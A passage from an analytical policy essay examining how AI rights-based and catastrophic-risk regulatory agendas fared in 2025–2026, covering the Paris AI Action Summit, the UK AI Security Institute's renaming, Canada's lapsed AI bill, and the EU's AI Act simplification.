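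Even the fuller version cannot explain why, in 2026, the same president accepted a form of government review after two years of denouncing Biden's. The technology had changed. PPC Land dates the concern in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic launched its first Mythos model. That model's skill at cyberattacks seems to have helped the catastrophic-risk agenda more than any alliance or truce between campaigners could have.

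The American election also does not explain the retreat in other countries. In Britain, the Conservatives founded the AI Safety Institute, but Labour defeated them in July 2024 and took "safety" out of the institute's name seven months later. The change of party may have made the renaming easier, but Labour had campaigned on a promise of a law on the most advanced models, so its victory gave people reason to expect stronger safeguards. The European Commission began to reopen the AI Act in 2025 under Ursula von der Leyen, who was also its president when it proposed the Act.

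Canada is a more awkward case. Justin Trudeau's Liberal government proposed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also dealt with privacy. The act would have made companies assess "high-impact" systems and reduce the risk of harm and biased results. In 2023 the government proposed amendments that added duties for general-purpose systems, so the bill then served both agendas. It was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Trudeau announced that he would resign and that the session of Parliament had ended. All unfinished government bills died with the session. The AI rules therefore lapsed two weeks before Trump's inauguration, without having been voted down.

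Before then, Yoshua Bengio had urged members of parliament to pass the bill quickly, even if it was imperfect, while many civil-liberties and human-rights groups wanted the government to withdraw the AI part and start again. This fits the rivalry argument better than anything in the American record, because one side was working against a measure that a leading figure on the other side supported. The groups' objections, however, were to the bill itself and did not depend on anything Bengio had said about extinction. The government had drafted it with little public consultation, had largely excluded its own institutions from it, and had put enforcement under the ministry responsible for promoting the industry.

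The Liberals then won the April 2025 election under a new leader, Mark Carney, and could have brought the AI rules back. That June, Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for AI, said he would not revive the old bill wholesale and that the government would put more weight on AI's economic benefits and less on regulation. The party that had proposed binding rules thus gave them up while still in power. The American election may have influenced Canadian policy, because Carney was negotiating at the time with Trump, who objected to other countries' rules and taxes on American technology companies.

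## The Paris summit, the United Kingdom and competition between states

Three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, people from more than 100 countries met in Paris for the third international summit on AI. The French hosts had dropped "safety" from its name, and the United States and Britain both refused to sign the closing statement. Three days later, Britain dropped "safety" from the name of its AI institute. Emmanuel Macron had been France's president since 2017 and Labour had governed Britain for seven months, so the change of government in Washington can explain the French and British decisions only indirectly. The obvious alternative explanation is that both governments feared falling behind other countries.

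### The AI Action Summit

France and India chaired the AI Action Summit in the Grand Palais on 10 and 11 February 2025. It had five topics, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025): AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Neither catastrophic risk nor discrimination had a topic to itself. More than 1,000 people came to Paris, while the first summit, at Bletchley Park, was limited to 100 guests, according to *France’s AI Action Summit*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. France used the occasion to announce more than €109 billion of investment in AI.

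The earlier summits had led to the International AI Safety Report, in which about 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio summarised what scientists knew about the risks of advanced AI. They published it a week before the Paris summit, but it got little attention there. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who complained that people were discussing the report in "a little hotel room offsite".

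Banners in the main hall at the Paris summit read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025), published by the British defence think tank RUSI. They add that the programme left out any follow-up to the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul. Many of the companies had written their frameworks by then, according to CSIS, but on stage they talked about innovation and new products.

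The closing statement, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, was not binding. EU governments had discussed drafts at three meetings in January. The version in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated 7 February, is almost identical to the final text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), so diplomats had settled nearly all of it before the leaders arrived.

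Fifty-eight states, including China, signed the summit statement, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The statement called for AI to be "human rights based" and "safe, secure and trustworthy", and listed gender equality, linguistic diversity and consumer protection among the subjects that needed more thought. It did not name bias, discrimination or surveillance. It praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the companies' voluntary commitments, but did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Its most concrete measures were a platform to support public-interest AI and observatories to study AI's effects on jobs and energy use.

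### Vance's speech and the two refusals

JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Vance, 2025, *Remarks*). He promised that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that the administration would avoid excessive regulation, that AI would stay free of "ideological bias", and that it would create jobs for American workers.

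Vance gave supporters of both agendas reason to feel attacked. He warned that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. He also accused governments, businesses and non-profits of using AI to advance "social agendas", citing image generators that portrayed George Washington as black. He was less dismissive of security, saying that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and that his administration would block them. The rights camp also worries about surveillance, but Vance raised it only as something that foreign enemies do.

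The United States declined to give its reasons for not signing the summit statement, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reported that Washington disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* cites a report in The Times that the Americans had insisted on leaving out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations.

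If the Americans did insist, they got only part of what they wanted. The final text refers twice to the UN General Assembly and welcomes an observatory on AI's energy use. It does not mention existential risk, but neither did the version of 7 February. The Americans may have had it removed before then, or the French may never have wanted it in, and the banners in the Grand Palais suggest that the French needed little persuading.

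Britain explained its refusal to sign, though not very clearly. A spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* said that the government agreed with much of the text, but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security". The prime minister's office said "This isn't about the US" in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). A British source cited by PYMNTS blamed particular wording that Britain had been unable to change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told the BBC that it was difficult to see what the government disagreed with.

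Observers on the catastrophic-risk side read Britain's decision not to sign the summit statement in opposite ways. Campos and Touzet thought it might show a willingness to defend the legacy of Bletchley. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought Britain's only coherent policy was to avoid annoying the Americans. Britain signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it evidently did not share the American dislike of environmental language. But its complaint about national security is odd, because the EU's copy of the statement has a footnote limiting it to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", the first of which Britain hosted.

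### What each agenda lost in Paris

Rights groups were disappointed. In *AI Action Summit*, the digital-rights organisation Access Now credited the statement with good intentions but found it "devoid of tangible action". It welcomed Current AI, a new fund for public-interest AI, but regretted that the organisers had invited few civil-society groups and given technology companies much more of a platform. In *AI Summit* (2025), ARTICLE 19, a group that defends free expression, called the human-rights language "weak and generic". It also complained that the summit had concentrated on private companies' use of AI and neglected its use in welfare, migration and policing, where some of the worst abuses happen.

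Macron's speech supports the same conclusion. He described the European model as one that protects intellectual property, creativity and children. CSIS pointed out that the European Commission had built its approach on fundamental rights, safety and trust since 2020, but Macron did not present any of these as distinctively European.

Campos and Touzet called the summit a setback for managing AI's risks worldwide and warned of an "AI safety winter". They found some comfort in the side events, where researchers presented a year's progress, and in the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

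The summits had never produced a law, so neither agenda lost one in Paris. The catastrophic-risk agenda lost more because Bletchley and Seoul had centred on it. The rights agenda had less to lose. More than 100 organisations had protested at being shut out of Bletchley, and the Paris text at least mentioned their subjects, though it made no commitments on them.

### People who welcomed the other side's defeat

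*AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (MacCarthy, 2025) shows the rivalry clearly. In the title, Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, mocks Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who had complained that the French "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley. MacCarthy repeated the claim that existential risk is a distraction and saw a chance to marginalise talk of it "once and for all". He even wanted the United States and Britain to sign the summit statement, because their signatures would have confirmed the defeat of that agenda.

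Yet MacCarthy wanted to keep much of what the catastrophic-risk agenda had achieved. He considered biological and chemical weapons and AI-assisted cyberattacks real risks, and he praised the American and British institutes for testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. He also hoped that work on bias would survive. The Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green took a similar view in *The Paris AI Summit*. They called the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats a "welcome shift", though they considered the summit as a whole a missed opportunity.

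On the other side, Daniel Eth, who works on AI governance, responded to reports of the leaked text before the summit ended. He argued that the United States should not sign if the statement avoided weapons and loss of control to concentrate on "DEI stuff". When the United States and Britain both declined to sign, he said he was proud of them. Mowshowitz agreed that they were right to refuse and called the statement "actively harmful", but he did not see the Americans as allies. In his account, they had demanded the omissions Eth was complaining about, then refused to sign because of the remaining language on diversity.

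These people were commenting as individuals, and none of them had a say in the outcome. MacCarthy published his article on 24 February, after the summit and the British renaming, and the Oxford academics also wrote after the summit. According to PYMNTS, a source close to the organisers had expected the Americans to refuse. The administration wanted no mention of existential risk, so it was unlikely to be acting on the advice of people who thought there was too little about it in the statement.

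The Future of Life Institute is a more plausible influence on Britain's refusal, because it urged countries not to sign the declaration, which it called vague and unambitious. That resembles the British complaint about a lack of clarity. But fifty-eight states signed anyway, and the British source's remark about wording suggests a disagreement among diplomats. No document or official has linked Britain's refusal to the institute's appeal. Even if the appeal persuaded Britain, the rights agenda lost only one signature on a statement that its own supporters considered empty.

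The main rights organisations did not join the celebration. ARTICLE 19 compared the cheerful tone in Paris unfavourably with the Bletchley declaration's warning about significant risks, and argued for "prioritising AI safety, grounded in human rights". Kate Crawford, a prominent critic of the AI industry, described the summit as a split between people who wanted expansion without guard rails and her own side, a "public interest camp" that supported labour, sustainability, safety and oversight.

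### Britain's institute drops bias

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on AI's use in chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would work more closely with the Ministry of Defence's scientists, and a new team would study criminal uses of AI with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

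It is hard to tell how much this changed. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would stay the same, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Kraus, however, points out that Britain had pledged in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. If the institute had done little on either subject, the rights agenda lost a pledge rather than an existing programme of work.

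Kyle (2025) gave his fullest explanation ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the parliamentary committee on science and technology. He wrote that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere. He mentioned the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports solutions to bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, meaning ways to check that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. These may help an employer improve its hiring software, but they do not replace a government laboratory that can examine the underlying model before thousands of businesses build products on it. MacCarthy made this point, arguing that bias should be addressed "at the model level" and not left to business users.

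Kyle's view of catastrophic risk extended beyond weapons and crime. In the letter, he cited Bengio's report to warn that danger might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. In a written statement to the Commons on the same day, Kyle (2025) called the institute critical to addressing that danger. Lutnick, by contrast, did not mention the danger from models themselves when he renamed the US institute. Around the time of the Paris summit, Kyle was also reported to be planning a law that would force companies to submit their models for testing.

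The change of government in Washington may have mattered more to the renaming than the one in Britain. Kyle's announcement came three days after Vance promised to protect free speech and keep AI free of "ideological bias", and his pairing of bias with freedom of speech sounds like an answer to Vance. Kyle may also have meant it to reassure the British public that the institute would not police opinions, since he told Onwurah that the change matched what people expected of such a body.

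The rivalry could have affected the decision only through persuasion, since Parliament did not vote on it. There is no sign that the catastrophic-risk camp asked Kyle to drop work on bias, and the rights camp did not present a common defence of that work. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, did not mention bias in her response to the renaming. She warned that using the most capable models in defence could itself endanger national security, and that superficial testing might lead to them being declared safe too soon (Khlaaf, 2025). She wanted evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships. On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services.

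### Why security protected one agenda

In the same week, the Paris signatories and the British government made almost opposite choices about what to leave out.

| Subject | Paris statement, 11 February | UK institute, 14 February |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights and gender equality | Named in general terms | Not mentioned |
| Bias | Not named | Explicitly outside its focus |
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Not named | Central to its work |
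| Fraud and child sexual abuse images | Not named | New criminal-misuse team |
| Loss of human control | Not named | A future risk, in Kyle's letter |

The British choices had more practical effect, because Kyle directed a team of scientists, while the signatories in Paris agreed on a text. They also show how the security framing could help the catastrophic-risk agenda. Defence ministries, intelligence agencies and the police already have budgets and a duty to prevent attacks. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen gives them information they want, whatever they think about superintelligence. Politicians can support the test without arguing about race or sex, and companies can accept it more easily than a rule about what they may sell.

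Work on bias has no such support from the security services. In the earlier example of software that scores women lower, an ordinary employer is responsible, and the state sometimes uses similar systems. Preventing the harm means restricting businesses and government departments, which gives both a reason to resist. The word "bias" had also become politically dangerous in Washington. According to Kraus, some Republicans believed that "AI safety" was often a euphemism for left-wing social policy. In April 2025, for instance, Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy non-profit of promoting safety standards that matched "Biden-era censorship around race and gender". Avoiding the subject was safer for an institute that wanted to keep working with American officials and laboratories.

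The security framing gave priority to harms that the state already treats as crimes or attacks, whether present or future. Fraud and sexual abuse images are harming people now, and Kyle set up a new team to work on them. Some of the rights agenda's concerns would also fit, such as a foreign government's use of AI to spy on dissidents. Most would not, because people who lose jobs or loans through a faulty model's decisions are seldom the victims of an enemy or a criminal.

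The framing also limits what advocates of the catastrophic-risk agenda can ask for. A security agency may want to find out what a model can do, then keep the answer secret or use the model for its own purposes. A government that wants to have the most powerful models first has little reason to ask developers to slow down.

### How well competition between states explains the retreat

In early 2025 governments of different parties turned away from safeguards, as the competition explanation predicts. Macron's centrists, Britain's Labour government and Trump's Republicans all put growth first. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the summit that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs" and launched a plan to raise €200 billion. Kraus also cites Japan, which passed a law to promote AI, and South Korea, whose new law some commentators considered much friendlier to innovation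 than the EU's.

France began to turn against binding AI rules well before Trump's return. It had proposed extending the EU AI Act to general-purpose models, but about 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. The three governments wanted European companies to compete in what their joint paper called "the global race of AI". In the meantime, ChatGPT had been released and the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. One of Mistral's founders had been Macron's digital minister, so it is hard to separate France's national ambition from Mistral's interests.

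In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came near the performance of the best American models at what appeared to be a fraction of the cost. This made the race seem closer. Shares in the American chipmaker Nvidia suffered record losses, and one of Trump's donors called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), the political philosopher Rob Reich attributes the turn from risk to opportunity to DeepSeek, France's ambitions and the movement for open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt.

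DeepSeek cannot have caused the summit's change of name, because the Commission was already telling EU governments in November 2024 that it planned to attend the "AI Action Summit". Its R1 model probably affected the mood instead. Mowshowitz thought that governments had panicked needlessly, because DeepSeek had not fully caught up and lacked good chips. He had also heard that Europeans took R1 as proof that they could compete. R1 thus gave both Americans and Europeans a reason to hurry, since Americans feared losing their lead and Europeans hoped to gain one.

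In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri describes how such fears lead to deregulation. A government assumes that whoever builds the most capable AI first will gain a lasting advantage, and that safeguards slow its own companies down. It therefore removes the safeguards and plans to restore them once it is ahead. Its rival does the same, and each cites the other as the reason it cannot stop.

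An example with invented numbers shows why this is hard to escape. Suppose a country that drops its rules while its rival keeps them gains a lead worth 4 points, and the rival loses 4. Suppose also that each country that drops its rules makes the world more dangerous, which takes 2 points from both countries because a pathogen or a cyberattack can cross borders.

| | B keeps its rules | B drops its rules |
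|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its rules** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −6, B: +2 |
| **A drops its rules** | A: +2, B: −6 | A: −4, B: −4 |

If B keeps its rules, A does better by dropping its own, because 2 is more than 0. If B drops its rules, A still does better by dropping its own, because −4 is better than −6. B faces the same choice, so both drop their rules and get −4, although both would have got 0 by keeping them.

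Abiri disputes the assumptions that make deregulation look sensible, including the assumption that a lead will last. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. If a lead is so brief that it is worth only 1 point in the example, a country does worse by dropping its rules. It gets −1 instead of 0 if its rival keeps its rules, and −4 instead of −3 if its rival has already dropped them. Each country should then keep its rules out of self-interest, even without a treaty or trust in the other.

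Abiri also disputes that safeguards slow companies much, and that winning without them would make a country safer. He argues that without safeguards, propaganda and cyberattacks would become easier first, then biological weapons, and eventually countries would race to deploy systems they cannot control. His evidence on speed is the weakest part of his case because, as he acknowledges, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. That research generally finds small effects on competitiveness, but a rule on car exhausts is only a rough guide to a rule that delays a model's release. The shrinking gap can also work against him politically, because a government that is only slightly ahead may fear even a short delay.

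Whether governments acted on this reasoning matters more for explaining the retreat than whether it was sound, and the record of their actions is mixed. In his farewell address in January 2025, Biden insisted that America and not China must lead in AI, but he also wanted safeguards. Both American parties believed in the race, and that belief did not by itself require either to give up safeguards.

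China's behaviour does not fit a simple race to deregulate either. Abiri sees signs of the same reasoning there, since the final 2023 rules on generative AI dropped a draft requirement for companies to obtain licences in advance. But although Chinese leaders believed they were in a race, they kept the controls that mattered most to them: security assessments, algorithm registration and the duty to uphold "core socialist values". China also signed the Paris statement, which the United States refused to sign, but the statement imposed no binding duties and so could not have slowed either country's developers.

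Competition between states is least able to explain why Britain dropped research on bias before anything else. A government institute's research on bias delays no company, so ending it does not directly help a country win a race. Ending it might help indirectly by pleasing Washington, but then American politics, not the race, would explain the choice of subject. A government concerned only with speed would have first cut the tests that might delay a powerful model's release, but Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

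## The EU's simplification of its AI rules

Changing the EU's AI Act required the consent of both the European Parliament and the Council, whereas Peter Kyle could change what the British institute would study by announcing it. So if a united front could have saved any safeguard, it was probably one in the Act. The amendment that the Parliament and the Council adopted in the summer of 2026 postponed most of the rights agenda's gains and left the catastrophic-risk agenda's gains almost unchanged.

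### The Draghi report and the liability directive

The simplification began as economic policy. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that the European Commission had requested. He argued that excessive regulation could put EU companies at a disadvantage, and that accumulated rules raise costs and keep new firms out of markets, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026).

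National leaders took up his argument that October and called for a "simplification revolution" in a declaration in Budapest on 8 November. From February 2025 the Commission proposed ten packages of amendments, called omnibuses. According to the Council of the EU's June 2026 press release *Artificial Intelligence*, the packages covered farming, chemicals, cars, food safety, defence and corporate sustainability as well as digital rules. A quarrel among AI campaigners cannot explain a programme this broad, and could at most have affected how the programme treated AI.

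The first AI measure the EU dropped was the AI Liability Directive, which had not yet become law. The Commission had proposed it in September 2022 to help people sue over harm caused by AI. A claimant normally has to prove that a company was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, which is hard when the company holds all the technical records. The directive would have made companies disclose evidence and allowed courts to presume certain facts unless the company disproved them. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* cites victims of discrimination by AI in recruitment as an example of people the directive would have helped.

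On 21 January 2025 Axel Voss, who was steering the proposed AI Liability Directive through the Parliament, set out a timetable for adopting it by February 2026. A public consultation opened on 3 February. On 11 February the Commission listed the directive for withdrawal, citing "no foreseeable agreement", as Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025) recounts. The Commission completed the withdrawal in October.

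Vance had criticised European regulation in Paris on the day the Commission published its list, and Datta and Hartmann (2025) linked the two events in *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation*. But the directive already had opponents in Europe. The Parliament's internal-market committee wanted to reject it as premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but that the proposal's future had already looked doubtful before the summit.

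Liability is a useful test of the rivalry argument because Arnold and Toner had named it as a measure both camps could support. In April 2025 the consumer organisation BEUC and five digital-rights groups, including ARTICLE 19 and Mozilla, asked the Commission to start work on new liability rules, in BEUC's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025). No catastrophic-risk group signed, but with only six signatories, it may be that none was asked.

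### Which risks the code of practice made compulsory

The agendas competed more directly over the code of practice for general-purpose models. The AI Act describes the duties of these models' developers in broad terms, and the code details how developers can meet them. Signing is voluntary. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the writing of the code and published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025.

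The March draft required developers of the most capable models to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Assessing other risks was optional, including those to privacy, free expression and non-discrimination. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* points out that discrimination had been on the compulsory list until then. Child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent were also optional, and civil-society groups protested this in CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025).

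The dispute depended on the Act's definition of systemic risk. As CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argued, the definition covers foreseeable harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, and the Act's preamble gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples. But the definition also requires the risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen easily meets that requirement. Hiring software can discriminate even if it runs on a crude model from ten years ago, so on a narrow reading its bias is not a systemic risk and belongs under the Act's high-risk rules instead.

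Civil-society participants in the drafting rejected the narrow reading, arguing in the 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) that risks to fundamental rights depend on how developers train and fine-tune general-purpose models. They had a practical point, since an employer who buys a product built on a biased model can do little about the model's training.

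The final code of July 2025 kept the same four compulsory risks. It left each developer to judge whether other risks, including those to fundamental rights, were systemic in its own model.

This was the only case in the EU where one agenda's concerns stayed on a compulsory list while the other's came off it. Bengio's role gave the catastrophic-risk camp a voice in the drafting, but there is no sign that he sought to have discrimination demoted or that hostility between the camps contributed to the change. The list could have held more than four items, so restoring the risks the rights groups wanted back would not have required removing loss of control. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, objected to the draft's choice of systemic risks. Its *EU AI Act* (2025) called two of the categories problematic and raised concerns about the effect on smaller developers.

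### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

Unlike the general-purpose rules, the high-risk rules depended on standards that were late. The Act requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate, for example, but leaves European standards bodies to work out how to measure accuracy. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. Without one, it has to interpret the Act for itself and risk a fine. Some governments were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules.

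By June 2025 Poland, which then chaired the Council's meetings, was suggesting that the EU "stop the clock" on the AI Act. On 9 July, 43 organisations opposed this in EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). They especially regretted that companies were using late standards as a reason for delay, since industry was mainly responsible for the standards being late.

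The Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. Under the proposal, duties for high-risk AI systems would begin six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other aids were ready, and no later than fixed dates in 2027 and 2028. The Commission did not assess the proposal's likely impact, because it considered the amendments "technical in nature". It estimated that they would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, which is less than one euro per EU resident. According to Niestadt, more than half of those savings would come from dropping a duty on companies to make sure their staff understood AI.

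Late standards cannot justify every change in the package. Under the Act, a company that sells software for a sensitive use can decide that its product is not high-risk because it does only a narrow task, but must record that decision in a public database. The Commission wanted to drop the recording requirement. More than 50 organisations objected in Access Now's *A call to EU legislators*. They cited the Commission's estimate that the change would save each company €100, and warned that regulators would lose track of how many companies had exempted themselves.

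The Council and the Parliament took the same view of the database. The table compares the Commission's plan with the resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring | Begin after standards are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | Begin on 2 December 2027 |
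| Duties for high-risk AI inside products, such as medical devices | Begin after standards are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | Begin on 2 August 2028 |
| Registering systems whose makers exempt themselves | Abolish | Keep, with fewer details |
| Using sensitive personal data to find and correct bias | Allow for more companies and systems, under a looser test | Allow for more companies and systems, but only when strictly necessary |
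| Staff knowledge of AI | Leave to governments to encourage | Companies must support it but need not guarantee any level |
| Labelling the output of generative AI already on the market | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 December 2026 |
| "Nudification" apps | Nothing | Ban from 2 December 2026 |

The Council adopted its position on 13 March 2026, and the Parliament adopted its own on 26 March by 569 votes to 45. Their negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. The Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

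Both bodies chose fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan for, but they chose the latest dates the Commission's plan allowed. That plan would have let the duties start earlier if the standards were ready, so the legislators gave the rights agenda slightly less on this point than the Commission had offered.

The Parliament's record as a defender of rights was also mixed. It restored, in weaker form, companies' duty to support their staff's knowledge of AI, and it joined the Council in insisting on the database and on strict limits for sensitive data. But it wanted to loosen the Act's rules for products that already have their own safety laws. Doctors, hospitals, consumer groups and product testers warned in HOPE's *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that this would take medical devices and toys out of the Act's direct scope. In the end, only machinery moved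 to its own safety law. For the other products, the Commission may lift particular duties where existing law gives equal protection.

The nudification ban was a new gain for the rights agenda. It followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The ban covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A company breaks it by selling a system for making such material, or a system that can foreseeably make it and lacks adequate safeguards. Users break it only if they intend to make such material. A year earlier, the code's drafters had let developers choose whether to assess the same harms.

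### A job applicant in September 2026

Suppose that in late August 2026 a vendor first releases the hiring software that scores women lower. An employer in the EU uses it in September and rejects a woman because of its score. The table shows what the law offers her.

| Protection | Without the amendment | With the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor must manage risks, check its training data and make human oversight possible | Yes | No |
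| The employer must tell her it used the tool and have a competent person oversee it | Yes | No |
| She can ask the employer to explain the tool's part in the decision | Yes | Doubtful |
| An equality body can demand the records that the Act requires | Yes, from the company | Only through the market regulator, and the vendor need not have kept them yet |
| Laws against sex discrimination and on personal data protect her | Yes | Yes |

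The amendment leaves the right to an explanation in doubt. Legislators did not postpone the article that grants it, so the article has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until December 2027. An employer could argue that no hiring tool is legally high-risk before then.

She may never get the protections the vendor would owe her for this version of the software. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, and the vendor can keep selling the same version to new customers. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 whichever system they use, but private employers have no such deadline. The vendor therefore has a reason to launch before December 2027 and change the design as little as possible afterwards.

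The original Act contained a similar exemption for tools launched before August 2026. Most applicants in September 2026 were probably dealing with older software, so they would have had little more protection without the amendment. Even with the new tool, the woman would have had less protection in practice than the left-hand column suggests, because there were no official standards and some national authorities were not yet in place. The liability directive would not have helped her by then either. Even if the EU had adopted it on Voss's timetable, national parliaments would probably still have been writing it into law.

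### Why one chapter moved and the other did not

The amendment does not change the articles that define general-purpose models with systemic risk and set out their developers' duties. Those duties had applied since August 2025, and the Council of the EU's *Timeline* records that enforcement of the Act's applicable rules started on 2 August 2026, as planned. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, also gained powers over many systems that developers build on their own models, and over AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

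The catastrophic-risk agenda's one loss was the Commission's power to give the code of practice legal force across the EU by approving it in a formal act. The Commission can still judge whether the code is adequate, and developers can still rely on it, so the loss matters only if a large developer refuses to sign.

The rights agenda lost much more than the catastrophic-risk agenda. It lost the liability directive and a compulsory place for discrimination in the code. Duties on hiring, credit and policing tools were postponed by sixteen months, and those on systems inside products by a year. These delays are less serious than a repeal, provided the new dates hold. Equality bodies also lost the right to demand the Act's records directly from companies, although they keep any such powers they have under other laws.

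The Act's separate chapters and starting dates made this unequal result easy to achieve, whereas both halves of Biden's order had fallen together. But they do not explain why legislators chose to delay the high-risk part. The high-risk duties depended on technical standards that did not exist, while the code for developers of general-purpose models had been finished since July 2025. This is a simpler explanation than a preference for the catastrophic-risk agenda. The same structure would have allowed the opposite result if the code had been late and the standards ready.

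### Whether the camps defended each other

Some groups from the two camps signed the same letters. The Future Society, a non-profit that works mainly on the risks of advanced AI, signed the July 2025 letter against reopening the Act, alongside Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch and other rights groups. Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank with similar interests, signed the April 2026 letter on products with Access Now and the European Network Against Racism. The Future Society and Pour Demain were thus helping to defend rules that mostly serve the rights agenda. The July letter defended the whole Act, so the rights groups that signed it were also defending the chapter on general-purpose models.

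But the catastrophic-risk groups were few, and they were missing from the more combative campaigns. None signed the letter on the database, and none was among the 41 organisations in EDRi (2026) that asked legislators on 15 April to reject the omnibus altogether. Amnesty International's *EU* repeated that demand after the deal of 7 May, and the groups that joined it were again from the rights side.

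Catastrophic-risk groups seem to have been absent more because they had little stake in the omnibus than because of the feud. Nobody was proposing to delay the duties they cared about most, and a group that finds the omnibus tolerable has no reason to demand its rejection. There is also no sign that anyone in the catastrophic-risk camp offered to give up the high-risk rules to keep the ones it cared about.

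More support would probably not have stopped the delay. The Parliament passed the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Even if everyone who abstained had voted against it, it would have passed by 423 to 231, and nearly 100 supporters would have had to change sides to defeat it. Many of those who abstained were also unlikely to become allies. The right-wing ECR group had announced that it would abstain because the law did not simplify the rules enough.

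The defenders had an advantage that American campaigners lacked, because the high-risk duties would have started automatically if the institutions had failed to agree by 2 August 2026, so a few weeks of obstruction might have been enough to bring them into force. But to obstruct a deal, the defenders needed allies among the governments or the large political groups, and support for delay was broad among both.

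The rights groups got most of what they wanted on the database, where the Commission's case was weak, without visible help from the catastrophic-risk camp. The EU's data-protection authorities supported them, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard thought the Council's position reflected some of those authorities' concerns. But companies no longer have to summarise their reasons for exempting themselves or list the countries where they sell the system. Perhaps a larger coalition would have saved those two requirements. Their loss is a small harm, but it is the most plausible one from the division between the camps in the whole amendment.

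### Elections, competitiveness and American pressure

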